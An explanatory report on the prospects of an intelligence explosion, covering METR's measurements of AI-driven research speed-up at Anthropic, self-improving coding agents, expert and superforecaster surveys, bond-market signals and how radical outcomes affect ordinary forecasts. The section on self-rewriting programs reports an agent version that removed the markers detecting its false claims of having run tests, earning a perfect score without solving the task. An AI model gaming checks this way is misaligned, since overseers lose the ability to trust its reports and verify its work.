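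Staff surveys can also be falsely reassuring. In February 2026 Anthropic used one to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

The best-known reason to distrust such estimates is an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 (the abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

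The slowdown result is out of date, since it came from older models and programmers with only moderate experience with AI. Kwa reports that by 2026 developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a new trial of the same kind. This suggests they find AI much more useful than before, but it also removes the best way to check whether they are right. The developers who refuse to give up AI are probably among those who gain most from it, so an experiment on the remaining volunteers could understate the benefit.

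People could feel 20% faster while being 19% slower, and nothing has shown that they have since become good judges of their own speed.

### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In April 2026 the company said that with Mythos Preview it was "well short" of a lasting doubling caused by AI. In its public risk report in August, it said research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

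METR's estimate of about two is higher than these statements suggest, mostly because it measures something different. Anthropic's standard in April was a doubling caused by AI, whereas METR's estimate includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own contribution is about 1.7, which is below two. METR also had scores from newer models. Even without these differences, METR's estimate couldn't have shown that Anthropic was wrong to say "less than two", because its uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3.

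The sharper disagreement is about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR read a private version of the company's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

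METR is right about this, because a reader who learns that research is "not yet" twice as fast will probably imagine something well below 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said that the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the company had already crossed it.

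### Research that nobody has specified in advance

METR's index doesn't measure how well AI chooses a research question, or whether it can recognise that a promising result is wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closer to testing this. It gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

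Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may judge another answer harshly. Still, the result that agents can do all the engineering but can't produce research that experts accept fits METR's account of AI as an assistant. If that pattern lasts, scientific judgement will be the slow step in research, as Narayanan expects.

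Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data, arguing that its models have made little progress on tasks taken from the company's real research, even as their scores on other tests have climbed. If he is right, AI has barely begun to speed up some of the work an intelligence explosion requires. But the tasks may be hard enough that models improve for a while before they start to pass, and results from OpenAI's models don't measure how useful Claude is to researchers at Anthropic.

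Neither finding contradicts METR's. AI assistants that judge results poorly can still make researchers much faster by writing their code and running their experiments, as long as people choose which results to believe. But this reliance on people may limit how long the speed-up can keep growing, since they will eventually have more results than they can assess.

### Whether the speed-up is growing

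Staff polls and code counts are poor measures of the speed-up's size, though they are somewhat more reliable for telling whether it is growing. If AI always wrote about twice as many lines as a person would for the same task, the count would overstate output in every quarter, but the growth from one quarter to the next would still be real.

Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5. With his model and Greenblatt's formula, those figures correspond to research moving at about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times its old pace. METR concluded that AI's share of the acceleration has been growing.

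Test scores don't yet confirm this. METR's factor of 1.9 compares two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after. If AI's help keeps growing, the later line should bend upwards, whereas a single improvement in working methods would make it steeper but leave it straight. One year of scores from a few models is too little to distinguish between these explanations. Scores from the unreleased models suggest a lasting change in pace rather than a single jump, but they don't show that the pace will rise again.

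It is even harder to tell from these data whether the acceleration could sustain itself. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year, so growing compute has contributed a lot to Anthropic's progress throughout the period METR studied. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to find that each new model helps enough to replace that contribution. The threshold of about 15% per index point is the amount of help required. METR didn't publish the measurements that would settle this, and some of what Anthropic removed may be relevant.

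### Programs that rewrite themselves

Some researchers have built small systems that improve themselves with no person choosing the changes. In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, then ran it on its own code. Successive versions got better at new problems when the model was GPT-4, but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5.

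Zhang, Hu and colleagues went further in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), building a coding agent that repeatedly edited its own program, including its tools and the way it checked its work. The system kept a growing collection of working versions to build on. The agent's score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The gains were smaller when the original agent proposed all the changes, so the improved agents had become better at improving agents, which is recursive self-improvement in a quite literal sense.

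But the language model inside the agent never changed. The system found better ways to use it, and there is a limit to how much tools can get out of a fixed model. An intelligence explosion would need new models, which take far more compute and time to build than a new version of a coding agent. The agent also improved at something a computer could score. On a separate task, the agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have run tests. One version removed the markers used to detect the false claims, which got it a perfect score without solving the problem.

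Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes closer to the full loop because it improved the training of the models it was built on. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to write and test many versions of an algorithm. It made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive reductions of 1%.

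## What researchers, forecasters, economists and markets expect

We can't yet tell from measurements inside AI companies whether progress will keep accelerating, so people often ask what experts expect. The probabilities experts give range from a few per cent to more than 50 per cent. Much of the difference arises because they are answering different questions. One may be estimating when AI could build its own successor, another when machines could do every job, and a third whether the world economy will suddenly grow much faster.

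### Company and university researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

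Almost all the researchers took the idea seriously. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. These answers are compatible because people can worry about a disaster they think is unlikely.

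Seventeen researchers described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of AI research, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about the last step. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while university researchers more often expected a major obstacle. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and described much of it as an enormous search through possible ways to build and train a model.

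People at AI companies say they have watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. They regularly discuss recursive self-improvement at work, and their leaders encourage it. University researchers work in a field with a long history of broken promises, and one said that colleagues might call anyone who raised the subject a crackpot. The more sceptical interviewees replied that AI companies need to impress investors, and several people at the companies acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for jobs there.

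Company researchers probably know more about the newest systems. Their advantage may grow, because half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research in-house. But if companies attract people who already expect an explosion, their staff would largely agree with one another even without inside information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

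The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the proportions holding each view, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited accepted. The researchers found ten of those 25 through personal contacts or other interviewees.

### The question closest to an explosion

AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it gave some of them a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", and 299 researchers answered.

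| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Slightly more than half of the researchers gave the argument at least roughly even odds. The average answer would be about 44% if each researcher were counted at the middle of their row's range. Many people who publish AI research therefore take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they don't broadly endorse it.

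This does not mean that researchers see a 44% chance of an explosion. The argument starts with "if" and concludes only that something "could" happen, so a researcher could accept it and still doubt that AI will do nearly all research this century. The question is also about technology in general, so someone who expects AI software to improve explosively while medicine and energy change slowly might have called the argument unlikely.

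Turning these answers into a forecast also requires an estimate of the chance that AI will be doing nearly all research by a given date. The closest event in the surveys is "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. In AI Impacts' next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the 50% date moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

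A 50% chance by 2042, multiplied by 44%, gives a 22% chance of an intelligence explosion that begins by around then. This estimate is crude because it combines answers from different surveys and treats agreement with an argument as the probability of an event.

It also depends on which of the survey's dates one uses. Researchers' 50% date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording and definition may explain part of it. Someone who started from 2098 would think an explosion by 2050 much less likely than someone who started from the earlier date.

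The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose that half the researchers are sure machines will reach the required level by 2035, and the rest are sure they won't before 2100. The average probability is then 50% in every year between, so the "50% date" could be any of them. Real answers are less polarised, but researchers still disagree enough that a small change in method can move the 50% date a lot.

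Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied, and 1,580 of the replies were usable. In 2023, most of the groups of researchers that AI Impacts could compare responded at similar rates, but people with strong opinions about AI's future may still have been more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. The organisers of the latest survey, however, think it probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at conferences. If company researchers generally expect faster progress, as the interviews suggest, including too few of them makes the survey's dates later.

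The same researchers gave a median chance of 10%, and an average of 18%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. These figures cover every way AI could do this, so they are not estimates of how an intelligence explosion would turn out.

A newer but much smaller poll asked about a looser term. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 26% thought this capability already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. About 6% said that superintelligence already existed,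 so some respondents were probably using these words very loosely.

### Two forecasts with dates

Chan and colleagues gave no probability for an explosion, but one of them, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has published a related forecast in his newsletter. *Automating AI Research* puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", with no human involvement. Clark calls this a reluctant view. He doesn't expect it to happen in 2026, but thinks someone might demonstrate it with a small model within a year or two.

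Clark's forecast depends on his view that ideas as important as the transformer are rare, and that AI research usually advances when people enlarge a system that works, find out what breaks and fix it. AI is rapidly getting better at such work. On the hardest part of a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 22% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, AI systems try to improve small language models through further training. In spring 2026 the best systems scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

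Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it could keep improving itself more slowly without them. That concession makes his forecast much less informative about whether an explosion will occur. If rare ideas matter as much as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a company could automate all the routine work and meet his condition in 2028, yet see little acceleration.

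The blogger Scott Alexander separates these possibilities more clearly in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and doubts that anyone else knows it either. Self-improvement could stall for lack of compute or become extremely fast. He thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on the question, but notes that even its forecasters have low confidence in their models.

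Alexander thinks capable AI might come early partly because self-improvement might speed up progress, so his 2034 date already allows for some acceleration. A forecaster who moved a date like his earlier to account for self-improvement would be counting the same effect twice.

### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, generally expect less from AI than specialists do. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. This question is at least about the pace of progress rather than a level of ability, though a threefold acceleration might fall well short of an explosion. Both groups answered before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

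The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not must be later. On the same condition, superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

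A disputed result from the same panel shows how easily such figures can be misread. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert sees a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. A reader objected that this misreports the answers, because the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a tenth of her colleagues to call it rapid, so she would answer 10% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress.

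Averages also hide deep disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". That would be an enormous change, but more like electricity, to which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI, than like an intelligence explosion.

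In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and disease estimated the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the participants' answers about AI, both from the tournament and from a survey that many of them completed afterwards.

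| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for an AI system that passes four demanding tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% |
| Chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 (later survey) | 3.8% | 16% |
| The same, by 2100 (later survey) | 3% | 10% |

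The four tests in the first row include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, and a difficult Atari game that the system must learn from no more than 100 hours of play.

The last two rows contradict each other. If the economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070, it has also done so before 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower than the one for 2070. Both groups gave a lower probability for 2100. People who had thought carefully about AI for months apparently had no settled view on explosive growth, and their answers depended on how and when someone asked.

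Debate did not resolve the differences between specialists, either. During the tournament, superforecasters' estimates for the first question moved closer together, while those of the AI experts, who numbered only nine, moved further apart. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range answers, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. That gives people a reason to answer now, but it also rewards them for repeating a mistake that the others share.

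### What economists and bond markets suggest

Economists studying AI feedback have built models more readily than they have estimated probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues say their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they don't say how likely it is.

Bond prices may offer evidence of investors' expectations without a survey. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon, whether they expect great prosperity or catastrophe. People have little or no reason to save for 2050 if they expect to be very rich or dead by then. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

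A textbook formula expresses the optimistic half of the argument:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth rate of consumption

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year, θ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If they confidently expected 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. Between 2023 and 2025, real rates on long-term American government bonds were mostly between 1% and 3%, so investors as a group didn't confidently expect explosive growth.

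Investors could still have thought an intelligence explosion quite possible. Suppose a bond would normally pay 2% a year after inflation, but investors believe an intelligence explosion might make the money worthless to them before they receive it. If they see a 20% chance of this, they will pay 20% less for the bond. The table shows how much its yield would rise.

| Chance that the money becomes worthless first | Yield on a 10-year bond | Yield on a 24-year bond |
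|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 19.8% | 9.1% |

If investors saw a 50% chance of an explosion within ten years, bond yields would be clearly higher. But a 20% chance by 2050 would add only about one percentage point, even on the extreme assumption that an explosion would make money worthless. Long-term American real rates rose by roughly that much during 2023, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect an explosion very soon, but they reveal little about whether investors see a substantial chance of one by mid-century.

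The evidence that rates respond to such beliefs is mixed. Chow and his colleagues found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the theory requires. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields on American bonds typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields should have risen if investors had read each release as a sign of coming transformation.

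Critics also doubt the link between expectations and saving. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, to own shares or property before their wages disappear, and this would push interest rates down. Rates can also rise without anyone expecting an intelligence explosion, for example because AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres. And if most investors have never thought seriously about an intelligence explosion, prices reflect that inattention rather than a judgment about how likely it is. Investors who have thought about it can bet against the others, but they may wait decades to profit.

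### The record of AI predictions

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI for more than seventy years. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions that gave a date, 62 of them from experts. The experts' dates differed by decades. About a third of the experts chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a slightly larger share of the journalists and other non-experts. Many of the 15 predictions that had already failed had also given a date 16 to 25 years ahead.

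Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of being better than anyone else at predicting human-level AI. This is roughly what psychologists would expect, because people become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. The only predictions of human-level AI that had been tested were those whose dates had passed without it. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the data didn't support a popular joke that AI researchers expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifetime.

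The review is good evidence that experts lacked a reliable method, but weaker evidence that they were too optimistic. Only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012, so the failures were bound to look too optimistic. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2090 was also less likely to publish a prediction. A 2012 prediction that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away implies a date between 2027 and 2037, and may still turn out to be right.

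More recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. In AI Impacts' surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Predictors have always tended to say "about twenty years", which might explain the latest figure but not the 45 years that researchers gave in 2016. If the early forecasts had made good use of the evidence, later revisions should have been about as likely to make the date later as earlier. All three made it earlier. That suggests the early forecasts were too cautious, though there were only three revisions and each survey questioned a different set of people.

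The 2022 tournament is a better test because some of its questions have been resolved. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. An OpenAI model reached that standard in 2025. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which partly excuses the forecasters, but later forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating it.

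### What a good short-range record is worth

A forecast of an intelligence explosion contains at least two estimates: the chance that AI will be able to do AI research by some date, and the chance that progress will then accelerate dramatically. Benchmark results mostly concern the first. Forecasters who have underestimated AI on benchmarks therefore have good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but much less reason to change their minds about whether progress would then accelerate.

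Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do AI research by 2045, and a 30% chance that an intelligence explosion would follow within five years. Her forecast for an explosion by 2050 is about 12%. If she raises the first figure to 80% after seeing surprising benchmark results, the forecast doubles to 24%. But even if she becomes certain that AI will be able to do the research, her forecast can't rise above 30% unless she also raises the second figure. That figure depends on returns to research, compute and the time each generation of AI takes, and a high score in a mathematics competition is little evidence about any of them.

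Superforecasters' general record is also of limited help. They earned it mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, long periods or unprecedented events, and an intelligence explosion involves all three. Anyone who forecasts 24 years ahead will learn the results only once or twice in a career, so nobody has had much practice. Superforecasters often start from base rates, which is sensible for elections and wars, but plausible base rates for an intelligence explosion range from less than 1% to more than 50%.

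The superforecasters' figures of 8% and 3% therefore don't deserve more weight than the experts' higher ones simply because they came from superforecasters, who were less accurate than the experts where both groups have been tested on AI. The experts were also too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics, but that doesn't show they are too cautious about self-sustaining acceleration, which no one has a track record of predicting.

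Forecasters could start to build one by predicting how long a company will take to develop its next model, or how much faster a research team will work after switching to it. These questions concern the second step directly, and they would be settled within a year or two if companies agreed to publish the answers. METR's pilot question is close to this kind. By the end of 2029, it should be clear whether AI progress has become three times as fast, and which group's forecast was more accurate.

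## What becomes of an incremental forecast if a radical outcome arrives

Forecasters writing about 2050 don't know whether AI progress will keep accelerating. If an intelligence explosion happens, an incremental forecast could be wrong in either direction. AI might make the world economy grow so fast that a prediction of doubled output turns out to be far too low. It might also help cause a war or a plague that ruins the economy, or lead to human extinction.

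A forecast of output could prove far too low even if people lost control of machines. The machines might still build factories and power stations, so output could rise a hundredfold while people lost everything they valued.

### Steady growth is only one long-run path

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the long-run possibilities into four families. Humanity could go extinct. Civilisation could repeatedly collapse and recover. Technology could stop advancing not far above its present level. Or technology and wealth could radically change the human condition, gradually or suddenly, which he calls posthumanity.

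Bostrom argues that repeated collapse and a plateau both become less likely over longer periods. Repeated collapse requires a cause that keeps ruining civilisation without ever destroying it permanently or allowing it to break out of the cycle. A plateau requires either an obstacle on every route to radical change, including biotechnology and AI, or a worldwide halt to research that lasts for tens of thousands of years. If civilisation had only a 1% chance per century of either being permanently destroyed or changing radically, the chance that neither had happened would be 37% after 10,000 years and almost zero after 100,000.

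Even ordinary growth would make the world very different if it lasted. Bostrom calculated in 2007 that the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100 if growth continued at its pace of the previous half-century. His figure for 2050 implies growth of about 4.6% a year, which now looks too high. At 3%, the sevenfold rise would take until about 2073, but sustained growth would still make the world that rich.

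In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. An economy growing 2% a year doubles every 35 years, so after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people couldn't have travelled beyond it by then. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

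One could object that economic value doesn't depend on the number of atoms, since a good song needs no more of them than a bad one. Karnofsky accepts that people might get that much value from each atom, but says human life would have to change radically. He therefore expects steady growth to give way to stagnation, explosion or collapse. An explosion couldn't last long either, since an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years.

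The two arguments undermine the belief that steady growth is the natural state of the world and needs no defence, but neither shows that anything unusual will happen by 2050. The next 24 years are 0.3% of Karnofsky's 8,200 years, and at 2% growth the economy would be only 1.6 times as large by then. The likelihood of a break from steady growth before 2050 depends on the evidence about AI.

Karnofsky thinks some people should assume steady growth, rather than a radical future, and ask how to improve the world on that basis. But he thinks nearly all news and analysis already does this.

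### How two extremes can hide behind one number

A hypothetical forecast of world output in 25 years illustrates the effect of radical outcomes. Growth of 3% a year, which would bring output to about 2.1 times its present size, has a 70% chance. A hundredfold rise has a 20% chance, and a collapse to almost nothing has a 10% chance.

The median outcome stays near 2.1, because the poorest 10% of futures are collapses, the richest 20% are explosions and the middle falls among the ordinary ones. The mean is very different:

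0.7 × 2.1 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 21

Suppose the forecaster assumes that no break will occur and publishes a range around 2.1, saying she is 90% sure of it. The range will contain the truth only about 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). Her central estimate is fine, but it is a tenth of the average, and her confidence is much too high.

The table repeats the calculation for other invented probabilities.

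| Explosion | Ordinary growth | Collapse | Median | Mean | Chance that the "90%" range is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 90% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.1 | 21 | 63% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.1 | 40 | 18% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 100 | 61 | 27% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | Near 0 | 11 | 27% |

Ordinary growth is certain in the first row and has only a one-in-five chance in the third, yet both rows have the same median because the two extremes in the third row balance each other. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same central estimate while one expected an ordinary future and the other thought it improbable.

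The median changes abruptly once either extreme passes 50%. If the chance of collapse stays at 10% and the chance of an explosion rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from somewhere in the ordinary range to 100, although the forecaster has hardly changed her mind. The mean rises only from 50 to 52. Someone who watches only the median will see no warning as the chance of an explosion climbs from zero to almost 50%.

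The mean isn't a good replacement. No future in the example has an output of 21, so a government that planned for it would be planning for an outcome nobody expects. The mean also depends heavily on the size of the explosion, which is the least certain number in the example. An economy that grew by 3% a year for the first 15 years would have to grow by about 52% a year for the next ten to reach a hundredfold increase. If it grew by 15% a year in those ten years instead, output would rise 6.3-fold over the full 25 years, and the mean would fall from 21 to 2.7.

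Worse, the mean barely reflects the risk of catastrophe. If the 10% chance of collapse became a 10% chance of more ordinary growth, the mean would rise only from 21.5 to 21.7. People would care a great deal about that change, which might be the difference between extinction and a normal life. A forecaster who wants readers to understand the risks has to give each outcome and its probability rather than a single number.

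### Which forecasts would fail first

An intelligence explosion would overturn some forecasts sooner than others. Predictions about AI itself would fail first, followed by predictions about the wages of programmers and others whose work AI does well.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three ways AI might change the US economy by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by then. Pay in knowledge work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs, is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. A forecaster who had extended past wage trends would have overestimated programmers' pay and underestimated electricians' pay.

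Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the same model, says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the work thought it was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technology. The model can't produce the runaway growth that Davidson and colleagues study, and it leaves out robots. It is therefore more useful for showing which forecasts would fail first than how badly they would fail.

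Forecasts of national growth would probably fail later than forecasts of programmers' pay, because knowledge work is only part of the economy and many employers adopt new tools slowly.

Population forecasts should stay accurate much longer. About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly 3 billion people will be born before 2050. The world is likely to have between 9 and 10 billion people by then, so about two-thirds of them are already alive. Even a major medical breakthrough would change the total slowly. If medicine ended all deaths in 2040, and some 80 million people a year would otherwise have died, the population in 2050 would be less than 10% larger than expected.

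Buildings change slowly too. If a city replaces 1% of its buildings each year, 79% of those standing today will still be there in 24 years. But an office can lose its tenants long before anyone demolishes it, so a forecast of rents could fail decades before a forecast of the number of offices.

The climate of 2050 depends partly on gases already in the air and on power stations and vehicles already in use. An intelligence explosion could raise emissions, if new factories and data centres burned more gas, or lower them by making clean energy cheap. The oceans would still take decades to respond fully. Forecasts of economic harm from warming are less secure than forecasts of temperature. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked warming would be equivalent to permanently losing 5% to 20% of consumption per person. World output per person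 rose by about 860% in the twentieth century, so he expects other influences on growth to far outweigh that loss. If output per person rose a hundredfold, a 20% loss would still leave the world 80 times as rich as today on average, though some people could lose their homes and receive none of the gains.

These slow-moving forecasts are more likely to remain accurate after sudden abundance than after a catastrophe. People need decades to build a city or raise a generation, but a nuclear war could destroy either in a day. Extinction would make the population forecast wrong immediately, while an economic boom might hardly affect it before 2050.

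An acceleration confined to work such as programming and mathematics would leave most forecasts about other subjects accurate. Many forecasts would also be accurate if the acceleration came late. If an explosion began in 2045, for example, a forecast of the roads and schools a country would build by 2050 would have been right for most of the period.

Some forecasts might stay accurate even if AI advanced quickly, because adoption could be slow. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he expects AI to become superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, forecasts about AI could fail badly while forecasts about hospitals still looked sensible. The hospital forecasts might fail later, because superhuman AI could help employers overcome the obstacles that had slowed adoption.

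### Whether the forecast becomes moot

People sometimes say that an intelligence explosion would make ordinary forecasts irrelevant. The economist Arnold Kling said something similar about American public debt. In one of several scenarios he described for 2025, output per person had risen more than fivefold. In that case, he wrote, the country would repay its debt "the way someone who wins a million-dollar lottery pays off a car loan".

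A fivefold rise in 20 years would have required growth of about 8.4% a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, output per person was about $44,000 in 2005 and has since reached about $70,000, or 1.6 times as much. The rapid growth didn't happen, so forecasts of the debt still mattered. Kling wasn't necessarily wrong to consider the possibility, since he presented it as one scenario among several, but the outcome shows the risk of discarding a forecast because a radical change might make it useless.

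A conditional forecast is useful as long as some decision depends on it and its condition has a reasonable chance of being met. Suppose a city can build a flood barrier for $1 billion. The barrier would prevent $2 billion of damage by 2050 in an ordinary future and, at worst, would be worthless in any other. If an ordinary future has a 70% chance, the barrier prevents $1.4 billion of damage on average, so the city should still build it. The city needs the forecast of flood damage to make that decision, even though the forecast has a 30% chance of being irrelevant.

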